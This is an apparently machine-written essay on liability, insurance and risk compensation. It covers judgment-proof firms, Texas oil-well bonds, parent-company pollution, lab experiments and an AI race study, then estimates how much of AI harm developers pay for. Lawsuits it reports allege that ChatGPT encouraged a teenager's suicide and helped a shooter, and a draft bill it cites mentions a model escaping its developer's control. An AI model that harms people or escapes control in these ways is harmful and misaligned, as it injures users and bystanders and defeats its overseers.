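Insurance could make a small firm answerable for a large loss, but the firm has little reason to buy it. If the firm with assets of 500 insured itself against a loss of 10,000, 95% of its premium would cover harm that it would not otherwise have to pay for. Shavell finds that firms in this position buy no insurance if they are indifferent to risk, and may buy none even if they dislike risk.

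A law can require firms to buy insurance, but how this affects their care depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose the insurer checks whether the firm has taken the precaution that costs 10, and so charges a premium of 50 if it has and 100 if it hasn't. The firm then spends 10 to save 50, so the insurer has restored the incentive that bankruptcy had removed.

If the insurer can't check whether the firm has taken a precaution, the premium is the same either way, and the firm gains nothing from taking it. The firm may then take less care than it would without insurance. An uninsured firm with assets of 500 would pay 2 to halve the chance of disaster, because this cuts its expected loss by 2.5, but a fully insured one would not. Shavell gives the example of a power company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Without insurance, the company would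 have its own $200 million at risk, but if it is insured and its premium doesn't depend on inspections or staff training, it may cut back on both.

*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) concludes that compulsory cover improves care when insurers can observe it and reduces care when they can't. Insurers can usually check physical equipment more easily than the daily conduct of staff. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because officials feared it would make people careless.

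Even when the insurer can't observe care, compulsory cover can discourage activities that shouldn't happen. A firm that has to pay a premium of 100 won't undertake a project that earns 20. Safety regulation, by contrast, can make a firm take care, according to Shavell, but a firm that obeys the rules doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may still do too much of the activity.

Insurance also changes which safeguards encourage a firm to expand. An insured firm's premium covers the whole loss, so halving the size of a disaster lowers the premium as much as halving its chance. Either safeguard could lead the firm to expand, but because the premium reflects the full harm, the firm would do so only if the extra projects earned more than the harm they were expected to cause.

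### Oil wells in Texas

Texas provides one of the clearest tests of whether firms behave differently when they can no longer escape their liabilities through bankruptcy. When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't leak methane or contaminate groundwater. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, puts the typical cost at $20,000 to $180,000 per well. Around the turn of the century, a fifth of Texas operators had revenues below about $27,000 a year, so plugging a single well could cost them more than they earned in a year. An operator that went out of business could leave behind unplugged wells, known as orphan wells.

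In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring operators to obtain a bond, in effect private insurance against the damage they might leave behind. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set the price according to each firm's ability to pay and its safety record. Shavell expects compulsory insurance to lead firms to take more care when insurers price it this way.

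*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the rule's staggered start to measure its effects. Each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when they had to comply.

Many small firms left the industry. In Boomhower's year-by-year estimates, the share of all firms leaving rose from 9.2% in the year before the rule to 14.9% in the year it was introduced. The share rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of firms and barely changed among the largest fifth. The overall rate fell to 5.5% the following year, well below its level before the rule, which suggests that some of the firms would soon have left anyway.

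Among the smallest 80% of firms, oil and gas output fell by about 5% when the rule began to apply to them. Licence renewals in the three years before and the three years after had no clear effect on output.

The environmental changes were proportionally much larger. Before the rule, departing firms left about 0.08 orphan wells per lease they had operated, and afterwards they left about 0.025. The total fell from about 16 orphan wells a month to about 3. Nearly all of the improvement came from small firms. The rate of rule violations also fell by about 23%.

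Large firms could already pay for most of their damage, so a rule that worked by removing the protection of bankruptcy should have had little effect on them. A general change in the industry, such as higher oil prices or stricter inspections, is less likely to explain the improvement, because it would have had to affect small firms but not large ones.

The insurance requirement improved safety both by making drillers more careful and by changing which firms were in the industry. The drillers with the worst environmental records tended to leave, and most of their production passed to larger firms with better records. A study that followed only the surviving firms would have missed the second effect.

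Firms may also be able to avoid a liability by selling the asset that carries it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that American wells change hands often, and that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. These wells produce about as much afterwards as similar wells that kept the same owner, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. Small firms may be better at running old wells cheaply, but that would not explain why they plug fewer of them. A buyer with few assets can offer a higher price for a well if it doesn't expect to pay for plugging it.

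### Pollution by protected parent companies

In 1998, by contrast, the US Supreme Court narrowed parent companies' liability for their subsidiaries' pollution. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, and cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs about $43 million on average. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, some federal courts had made its parent company pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Court ruled that a parent was liable only if it had operated the polluting site itself or had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud.

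*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in regions where the ruling strengthened parent companies' protection with plants in regions where the courts had already followed a narrow rule. The study covered nearly 7,000 parent companies from 1994 to 2003 and compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Over the five years after the ruling, toxic emissions to the ground rose 5 to 9% at the newly protected plants relative to the others.

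The plants polluted more because they took less care, not because they produced more. Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment, but the plants made 15 to 17% fewer changes to equipment and processes to reduce pollution. Their use of cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping, did not change. In the worked model, D₂ rose while x stayed about the same. Someone who tracked only the firms' growth would have missed their response to the ruling.

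A parent's protection from a subsidiary's liabilities matters only if the subsidiary can't pay. As the theory predicts, the rise in pollution was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries and among parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Plants report their own emissions, although the government audits them, and around 85% of the records show no ground emissions at all. Newly protected plants had been doing more to reduce pollution before the ruling, so some of the later fall in those efforts might have happened without it. Other environmental rules still applied to working plants, which probably kept the effect smaller than it would be if liability were the only restraint.

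### Car insurance and traffic deaths

The evidence from drivers is less settled. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made insurance compulsory and some adopted no-fault laws, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the crash. These laws reduce what a careless driver can expect to pay to other people.

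Cohen and Dehejia used the changes in the law to separate the effect of insurance from the reasons people buy it, much as Cohen and Einav did with seat belts. They found that wider insurance coverage increased traffic deaths, and that no-fault laws increased them by about 6%. Other researchers have disagreed about no-fault laws. Loughran's 2001 study for the RAND Corporation, for example, found that these laws had no significant effect on accidents.

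A large effect would be somewhat surprising. Insurance doesn't protect a driver's body, and most people fear death or injury more than a lawsuit. Seat belts do protect the driver's body, yet the better studies of belt laws find no clear rise in deaths outside the car. If both sets of results are right, some drivers must respond more to changes in what they might owe than to changes in how badly they might be hurt. One possible reason is that drivers pay premiums regularly but seldom crash.

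### Banks and the value of future profits

Banks offer another test. Before the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks could lose more than they had invested, because they had to pay an extra sum if the bank failed, often as much as the face value of their shares. *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking* (Esty, 1998) compared banks under stricter and looser versions of this rule. Banks under stricter rules held fewer risky assets and were less likely to take on more risk when their net worth fell. This comparison is weaker than the one in Texas, because states and banks with strict rules may have been more cautious in other ways.

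A firm can also have a lot to lose even when its owners owe nothing beyond what they invested. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that when the law restricted competition, a banking licence was valuable because its holder could expect high profits for years. A bank that failed would lose those profits, so it had reason to be careful even though deposit insurance protected its customers. He found that banks with more market power held more capital and appeared less likely to default. As competition reduced the value of their licences in the 1970s and 1980s, banks took more risk.

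The argument applies to any firm whose expected future profits are worth more than its present assets. If the firm with assets of 500 also expected future profits worth 3,000, a disaster would cost its owners 3,500. Halving a 1% chance of disaster would save them 17.5 on average, so they would pay 10 for the precaution after all. For a young technology company, expected profits may make up most of what it can lose.

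Future profits raise the cap on what the firm can lose but don't remove it. If the possible disaster costs 10 million instead of 10,000, halving its chance is worth 50,000 to society but still only 17.5 to the owners, who would refuse to spend 20 on it. The prospect of losing the business therefore gives owners good reason to prevent disasters about as large as the business, but little reason to spend enough to prevent much larger ones.

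The argument also fails for a firm close to bankruptcy, because it has few future profits left to protect. Suppose a firm has assets of 400 and owes 500, so its owners will get nothing. A gamble with an equal chance of gaining 200 and losing 300 loses 50 on average. But if it succeeds, the owners keep 100, and if it fails, they are no worse off. Akey and Appel's finding that pollution rose most among firms near distress fits this reasoning. They also cite several studies in which troubled firms did not take more risk. Managers may want to keep their jobs, and lenders often watch struggling borrowers closely.

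A firm that avoids risky projects to protect its future profits has more room to increase its risk-taking when a safeguard makes disaster less likely. With 3,500 at stake in each of the ten projects and a 1% chance of disaster, the business group would expect to lose 35 on each and would undertake none. If a safeguard cut the chance of disaster to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to 3.5, and the group would undertake the seven projects that earn more than that. The expected harm to outsiders would then be 70, up from zero but still far below the 500 they faced from the less valuable group without any safeguard.

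### What a change of payer can reveal about safeguards

These studies compare firms or drivers that had more or less to lose by causing harm. None of them looks at what happened when a safer technology arrived, so they test moral hazard rather than risk compensation, and none of their figures is an offset. For example, the 5 to 9% rise in emissions measures how much less care firms took when their parent companies had less to lose, not how much of a new filter's benefit they would have lost by taking less care once it was installed.

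The studies support the offsetting models' assumption that a developer's restraint towards outsiders depends on how much it expects to pay for harming them. Evidence from oil wells and factories suggests that firms respond to expected payments in this way, particularly firms that might not be able to pay. It also suggests that firms respond in ways the simplest models leave out, by investing less in cleaner equipment and processes, selling the liability or leaving the industry.

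Testing compensation directly would require the same safeguard to reach firms with different amounts to lose. If a device that prevents blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) had become available to Texas drillers with and without bonds, a researcher could have compared how much more each group drilled and how much less it spent on other precautions. The bonded drillers should have started out safer and offset more of the device's safety gain through these changes. A device that only contained the spill after a blowout should have changed the unbonded drillers' behavior little, as long as the damage still exceeded what they could pay.

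## Experiments on risk borne by oneself and by others

Economists who study oil wells and factories have to wait for a legislature or a court to change who pays for harm, but experimenters can choose who gets a safeguard or who pays for a loss. If they choose at random, careful people can't pick the safer option for themselves.

### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes, which few cars had in the early 1980s, keep the wheels turning during hard braking so that the driver can still steer. The brakes had done well in tests, and the German researchers Aschenbrenner and Biehl wanted to know whether they would also prevent accidents in ordinary traffic. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes their trial, in which they randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without the brakes. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data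 on acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Following Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, they hypothesised that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run.

Wilde later reported that the taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without them. Random assignment makes this more convincing than a comparison of people who bought the brakes with people who didn't. The brakes could have worked less well in traffic than on a test track, but the researchers also found evidence of compensation. They identified six mechanisms, including inattention among drivers who felt safer and a tendency to overestimate the brakes' protection in certain conditions. These two are more like the case of the developer that misjudges its safeguard than a deliberate decision to trade safety for speed.

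The trial provides less evidence about other road users. Unlike a seat belt, anti-lock brakes can protect a pedestrian directly. *Positive Externalities from Active Car Safety Systems* (2013), which uses a large set of German accident data, finds that the brakes also reduce the damage when another driver causes the accident. If taxi drivers offset all of this protection, people outside the taxi would be no better off, but not necessarily worse off. Who gets hurt could also change even if the number of accidents did not, because a taxi that stops more sharply may avoid the car in front but be hit by the one behind.

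Every driver in the trial could have been hurt in a crash. The researchers varied the brakes but not the driver's own risk of injury, so their results can't show how someone who was personally safe would have responded.

### Taking risks with someone else's money

*Risking Other People's Money* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2020) studied people who decided how much risk others would bear. The sample was large and varied, whereas many laboratory experiments rely on students. Some of the decision-makers were paid through either a hedged contract or a tournament, which gave them a financial reason to increase the risk.

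An invented example shows how hedged pay can reward a manager for taking large risks that only his clients bear. A manager holds £100 for each of two clients and can bet it on a coin toss that either loses the stake or turns it into £250. He bets one client's money on heads and the other's on tails. One client will end up with £250 and the other with nothing, but the total is £250 however the coin lands. If his fee is a tenth of the total, he is certain to receive £25, compared with £20 if he had left the money alone.

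In a tournament where only the manager with the best result gets a bonus, a large gamble improves a manager's chance of coming first, and a disastrous result leaves the manager no worse off than coming second.

In the 2013 version of the study, Andersson and colleagues compared these decision-makers with a baseline group that had no such incentives. The incentives strongly increased the risk to which decision-makers exposed other people, though less so among altruistic people. In the published version, they conclude that people responded to the incentives with little apparent concern for those who bore the risk, and that this result hardly requires "financial psychopaths".

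These incentives rewarded people for exposing others to risk. *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, a 2016 paper by the same four economists, reports that people are less loss-averse when deciding for others even without such a reward. Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain, so weakening it removes some of the caution that people show with their own money.

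### Markets that harm an outsider

The person at risk in these experiments is a kind of client. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) instead studied harm to people outside the transaction. In their laboratory market, firms could make a product cheaply at a third party's expense or spend more to reduce the harm. If everyone cared only about money, firms would make the cheap version and consumers would buy it.

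In the Swiss experiment, many firms and consumers kept choosing to avoid the harm, and the more responsible product sold at a higher price, so consumers paid part of the cost of protecting strangers. However, not all of them did, and a harmful trade needs only one willing seller and one willing buyer. A careful firm can't protect outsiders from the harm caused when its customers switch to a cheaper rival.

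In *On the scope of externalities in experimental markets*, Bartling, Valero and Weber (2019) tested whether people care less about harm when it is divided among many people than when it falls on one, using markets of each kind. An online atlas of replications lists the experiment as a successful replication of *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* and quotes the 2019 paper's finding that spreading the harm only slightly changed people's willingness to prevent it.

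This is mildly encouraging news about diffuse harm from AI, because developers' staff or customers may care about such harm even if the developers don't have to pay for it. But diffuse harm from AI is often hard to trace as well as thinly spread, and this comparison tests only the effect of spreading harm across many people.

### Liability in the laboratory

In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (2013; journal version 2014), Angelova, Armantier and colleagues tested whether people take more care when they have to pay for harm to a third party. Students at the University of Jena first added up numbers to earn their starting money, so that they would think of it as their own. The two lowest scorers in each of the six sessions went home, which left 180 participants in total.

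Each "firm" had 40 units of money, worth about €6.70. Its potential victim was another student in the room, who had either 30 or 50 units and could do nothing to affect the outcome. Each of five rounds carried a 5% chance of an accident that would destroy all the victim's money. The firm could pay 1 unit, about 17 cents, to reduce this chance to 1% for that round. All the students made decisions as the firm and learned only afterwards which role they really had. They then played another five rounds with new partners, and the experimenters paid them for one of the two sets of rounds, chosen at random.

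The experiment compared strict liability and negligence with no liability. A liable firm had to compensate the victim as far as its money allowed. Under negligence, buying the precaution in that round counted as proper care. A purely self-interested firm would never buy the precaution without liability and would always buy it under either of the other rules.

The table gives the average share of decisions in which students bought the precaution. The last two columns give the shares of students who almost never and almost always bought it.

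| Rule | Victim could lose 30 | Victim could lose 50 | Almost never bought | Almost always bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% | 8% | 37% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% | 10% | 43% |

With both sizes of loss combined, the averages were 50% without liability, 66% under strict liability and 70% under negligence. Liability clearly increased care, but by 16 to 20 percentage points, whereas the theory predicted a rise from zero to 100%. The difference between the two liability rules was not statistically significant.

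When students had nothing to gain from the precaution, they still bought it half the time, which self-interest can't explain. Without liability, those who described themselves as more selfish bought it less often, but this difference disappeared under either liability rule. Liability seems to have worked mainly by making these students behave more like the others.

A firm could always fully compensate a victim who lost 30 units but never one who lost 50. Under liability, investment in the precaution did not differ significantly between the two cases. This fits Shavell's theory of judgment-proof firms but doesn't test its most worrying prediction, that firms with too little to lose will neglect precautions. The precaution reduced the chance of an accident by four percentage points, so it was worth its cost of 1 unit to any firm that stood to lose at least 25 units under strict liability, or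 20 under negligence. The firms always had 35 to 40 units left, so even those that couldn't pay in full had enough to lose to make the precaution worthwhile.

Testing a firm with 10 units would have been better, because under strict liability the precaution would have saved it only 0.4 units on average. The poorest firm in the experiment could still pay 70% of the larger loss, and no AI developer could pay anywhere near that share of the damage from a catastrophe.

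Without liability, students in the second set of rounds invested significantly more when the victim could lose 50 units than when the victim could lose 30. No such difference appeared under liability. Angelova and colleagues suggest that liability may have crowded out concern for the size of the victim's loss. This was one of several comparisons, so the result may be due to chance. If it is real, it matters for very large harms, because a firm's concern for victims can keep growing with the harm even after its legal bill has reached everything the firm owns.

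The law may also influence people who have little to fear from it. In the experiment in *Laws and Norms*, participants chose between actions that benefited them but might impose losses on strangers. In some versions, enforcement was too weak for the expected penalty to deter a self-interested person. Liability rules strengthened pro-social behaviour, and strict liability appeared to have a larger effect than negligence.

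In the worked model, concern for others has the same effect as a larger internalized share, so a conscientious developer would go more slowly than an indifferent one but might compensate more. How much conscience restrains a company is uncertain, because a student who spends 17 cents to protect a stranger's €5 might behave differently if protecting the stranger meant giving up a product launch.

### A race in which players risk their own earnings

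Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added a rival in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and used 338 of them in their main analysis. Pairs of players took the role of companies in a technological race, and each player chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Races lasted nine to ten rounds on average.

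A Safe move took a player one step forward and an Unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

The winner, or either player in a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of a setback.

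The level of risk made little difference. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no such difference. Players' willingness to gamble, measured before the race, did not predict Unsafe play either.

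The 10% group was added later. Its players chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two groups in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. More than two thirds of the 10% group were South African, compared with less than a quarter of the 60% group, so the groups differed in nationality as well as in the risk they faced.

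If the difference is nevertheless real, it gives a rough idea of how much players would compensate for a safeguard. A winner who played Unsafe 56.4% of the time at a maximum risk of 90% had a 51% chance of a setback. A safeguard that cut the maximum to 10% would reduce this chance to 5.6% if the player's conduct didn't change, or to 6.4% if Unsafe play rose to 64%. The extra Unsafe play would therefore offset less than 2% of the reduction in the player's risk. But if each Unsafe move also endangered a bystander whom the safeguard didn't protect, the same change in conduct would increase the bystander's danger by about 13%.

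The prize helps explain why players responded so little to risk. In a nine-round race, each player earns 59 units if both always choose Safe. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that single move carries only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings to about 99 units. If both players respond to this incentive by choosing Unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7 units.

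The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. The regressions imply that if a player who had just chosen Safe had a 50% chance of switching to Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival, that chance would be about 65% after an Unsafe move.

The evidence on trailing is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, falling one more step behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 56 or 57%, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions. In that regression, raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% lowered a 50% chance to about 45%, which was not significant. The estimated effect of falling one more step behind was therefore slightly larger than that of a ninefold increase in risk, but both estimates are imprecise. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further behind were, if anything,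 less likely to choose it again.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal. Earlier moves influence both the score and what players do next. Two players who start aggressively may keep choosing Unsafe for the same reason they began that way, even if neither is reacting to the other.

A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so this experiment doesn't test how people behave when outsiders bear the harm. But it shows that many people will accept a considerable risk to themselves to win a race, which makes it hard to rely on developers' own losses to keep them careful.

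### Varying the safeguard and the victim separately

The Munich trial varied the safeguard but not who would suffer in a crash. The Jena experiment varied who paid for the harm, but everyone had the same precaution available. In the AI race experiment, the risk varied but always fell on the player. To measure how offsetting depends on who bears the harm, an experimenter would have to vary the safeguard and each participant's share of the harm independently.

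A new experiment could start from the Jena design. Each player would choose a speed from 0 to 10, and a higher speed would earn more but increase the chance of losses for both the player and a real bystander. After several rounds, one group would receive a safeguard that halved the player's own danger, a second group would receive one that halved the bystander's danger, and a third would receive one that halved both. A fourth group would receive no safeguard, to control for any tendency to speed up with practice. Within each group, the experimenter would randomly assign players to pay none, a tenth or all of the bystander's losses.

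The experimenter could then compare behaviour in these twelve combinations with the worked model's predictions. Players who pay nothing would be particularly informative, because they have no financial reason to respond to a safeguard that protects only the bystander. If they sped up anyway, they must previously have been holding back for the bystander's sake. The experimenter could then measure how much of the safeguard's benefit was lost because they relaxed that restraint.

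The experimenter could also include players with too little money to pay for a bystander's loss, and test whether they speed up more when a safeguard makes the loss less likely than when it reduces the loss to an amount they still can't pay. Giving half of the players a rival would then show whether competition already makes them so careless that a safeguard can't reduce their caution further.

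## How much of the harm from AI a developer would pay for today

The fraction of the harm from its AI that a company would pay for depends on courts, regulators, customers, insurers and investors, whereas an experimenter can set the fraction directly, for example by telling a player to pay a tenth of a bystander's losses. There is little evidence about how large the fraction is for AI companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), direct studies of how much AI developers invest in safety are lacking, and the case for expecting too little investment comes mostly from economic theory.

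The estimates below are therefore rough judgements, based on the law and reported cases up to early December 2026. They apply to a large American developer deciding whether to release a system, before any accident has happened.

| Type of harm | Lawsuits | Fines | Lost business | Insurance premiums | Company value | Rough share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To customers | Possible, but contracts limit damages | Small | Large | Small | Falls if customers leave | Half or more |
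| Traceable, to an outsider | Possible, but hard to win | Small | Some, after publicity | Small | Falls if many people sue | 10–40% |
| Diffuse | Rare | Small | Little | Almost none | Barely changes | Under 5% |
| Catastrophic ($10 trillion) | Up to the company's assets | Tiny | Possibly all | Tiny | Possibly all | Under 5% |

A company that pays damages or loses customers is also worth less, so adding all the columns would count some losses twice.

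### Customers can leave

Economists generally accept that market forces push companies to make products safe for the people who buy them, as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains. If a faulty AI agent loses a bank's money, the bank can cancel its contract and warn other banks. The developer may then lose more in future sales than the bank lost in the accident.

Contract terms can limit how much a developer pays in lawsuits. OpenAI's standard terms for individual users have limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could then recover at most $240, even if a wrong answer cost them $5,000. Courts are less willing to enforce these limits when someone has died or been injured.

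Developers also dispute who caused the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's reply, which attributed the harm to Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. Customers' main protection is therefore the ability to take their business elsewhere, which works best for large customers who can see what went wrong.

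### What an outsider has to prove

An outsider has no subscription to cancel and no contract with the developer, so a claim for damages usually has to rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs even between people who have no agreement. In a negligence claim, the outsider must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. In a product liability claim, a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes can sue the car's maker without having bought the car. Whether an outsider can bring this kind of claim over an AI system depends largely on whether courts treat the system as a product.

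Proving what caused a harm is often difficult. The current International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread across the developer, the firm that builds an application on the model, the business that deploys it and the user. A pensioner who loses $8,000 to a caller with a cloned voice may never learn which model produced the voice, let alone which missing filter would have stopped it.

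Even if she does learn this, the developer may not be liable for what a criminal did to her. Courts often hold that a company isn't responsible for someone else's deliberate crime, unless it could have foreseen the crime and had a duty to prevent it.

In most American states, businesses also generally have no negligence claim for pure economic loss, which is money lost without an injury or damage to one's property. If an AI agent disables a payment network for a day and a café loses $3,000 in sales, the café generally can't recover the money from whoever disabled the network, because its own equipment still works. If cafés and shops across the country lose $1 billion in this way, the developer may owe damages only to the payment company.

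Some losses are too small to sue over. If 50 million people lose $20 each, the harm is $1 billion, but nobody hires a lawyer to recover $20. A class action can combine the claims if they are similar enough.

A victim must overcome all of these obstacles to win, so the chances multiply. In a hypothetical case, a victim has an 80% chance of identifying the developer, a 50% chance of proving the cause and a 50% chance of persuading a court to hold the developer liable despite the user's conduct. The chance of winning is then 20%, and if a successful claim recovers 70% of the loss, the developer's expected payment is 14% of the harm. Bad publicity and legal fees would raise the developer's total cost, so the table's range extends well above 14%.

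### Lawsuits by people who never used the system

In an early case brought by a third party, the American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false report that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users that its system made mistakes, and Walters had not shown any financial loss. The case is limited evidence about physical harm, but it illustrates how a warning to users can help defeat a claim by someone who never saw it.

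Several pending cases concern violence. Victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and their families allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports its arguments that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI also claims free-speech protection under the First Amendment, which a victim's widow has disputed.

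Another federal judge in Florida had already allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead in May 2025, but that case concerned harm to a user. The shooting cases will test whether the same reasoning extends to people whom a user attacked. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the shooting cases in late November 2026.

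British Columbia, a school district and private plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had closed an account attributed to the attacker months earlier but did not tell the police, which the province argues was negligent. OpenAI says that the conversations did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered that most of the conversations become public, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Her order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable, but publicity can drive customers away before any verdict.

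If courts accept the province's argument, monitoring could increase the share of the harm a developer pays for. A developer that detects dangerous users would find it harder to say it could not have known, so it would have more reason to act on what it finds. But it might also have a reason to monitor less, unless the law required monitoring.

### Diffuse harm

Bengio and colleagues treat companies' weak incentive to prevent diffuse harm as a market failure. *Both eyes open* (2023), a modelling paper on AI regulation, likewise says AI companies are unlikely to take into account the harm misinformation does to citizens.

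The risk of losing customers puts little pressure on a developer to prevent harm to third parties. A company that uses a model to write thousands of fake product reviews is a satisfied customer, and the shoppers it misleads are not the developer's customers, or don't know that they are. If 50 million shoppers lose $20 each and a public prosecutor eventually obtains a $20 million settlement from the developer, the developer has paid 2% of the $1 billion in harm.

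Copyright is the main counterexample. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, far more than the price of a copy. A developer can therefore pay more than the harm it caused when a statute sets the damages for each violation.

The authors had unusual advantages, however. The downloads left records, the books could be listed, and American copyright law allows damages without proof of loss. Someone who receives a scam email or votes because of a false story has none of these advantages. The case also concerned how the company obtained the books, not what its models later wrote.

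### European liability law

European law will soon remove some of the obstacles to compensation for injured third parties. The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems. Anyone who suffers injury, or damage to property that is not solely for professional use, can claim from the manufacturer without showing that it was careless, even if they did not buy the product.

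The claimant must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, which should help claimants when a user's conduct is part of the cause.

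The directive does not cover pure economic loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination on their own, and businesses cannot claim under it. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault and causation easier to prove in other claims, but the European Commission announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. European law will therefore protect a cyclist injured by a faulty AI system better than a café that loses a day's sales because of one.

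### Fines that do not grow with the harm

A regulator can fine a developer even if no victim sues. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. This is a serious penalty for poor record-keeping, but it would be 0.015% of the harm from a catastrophe that did $10 trillion of damage.

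American state penalties are far smaller. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every eleven minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws leave enforcement to the state and mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

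The size of these fines depends mainly on which rule the developer broke, and they are capped no matter how many people are hurt. They can still prompt a developer to install a required safeguard, because the safeguard may be cheap. But once the developer has complied, the fines, much like a negligence rule, give it little reason to limit how widely it deploys the system.

### Bills to extend or limit liability

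Some proposals in the US Congress would increase what developers owe outsiders. The AI Agent Accountability Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents. Developers would be liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Murphy says that executives could face prison. That would matter even to executives whose company could not pay for the damage, because the limit on what a company can lose doesn't protect them from jail.

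Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators have also discussed a duty of care for AI companies. Under a draft Senate bill, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft would also override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

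Such a block could cost a developer sales before anyone is hurt. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which a federal judge could halt a model that posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The judge's power would therefore not cover many kinds of diffuse harm.

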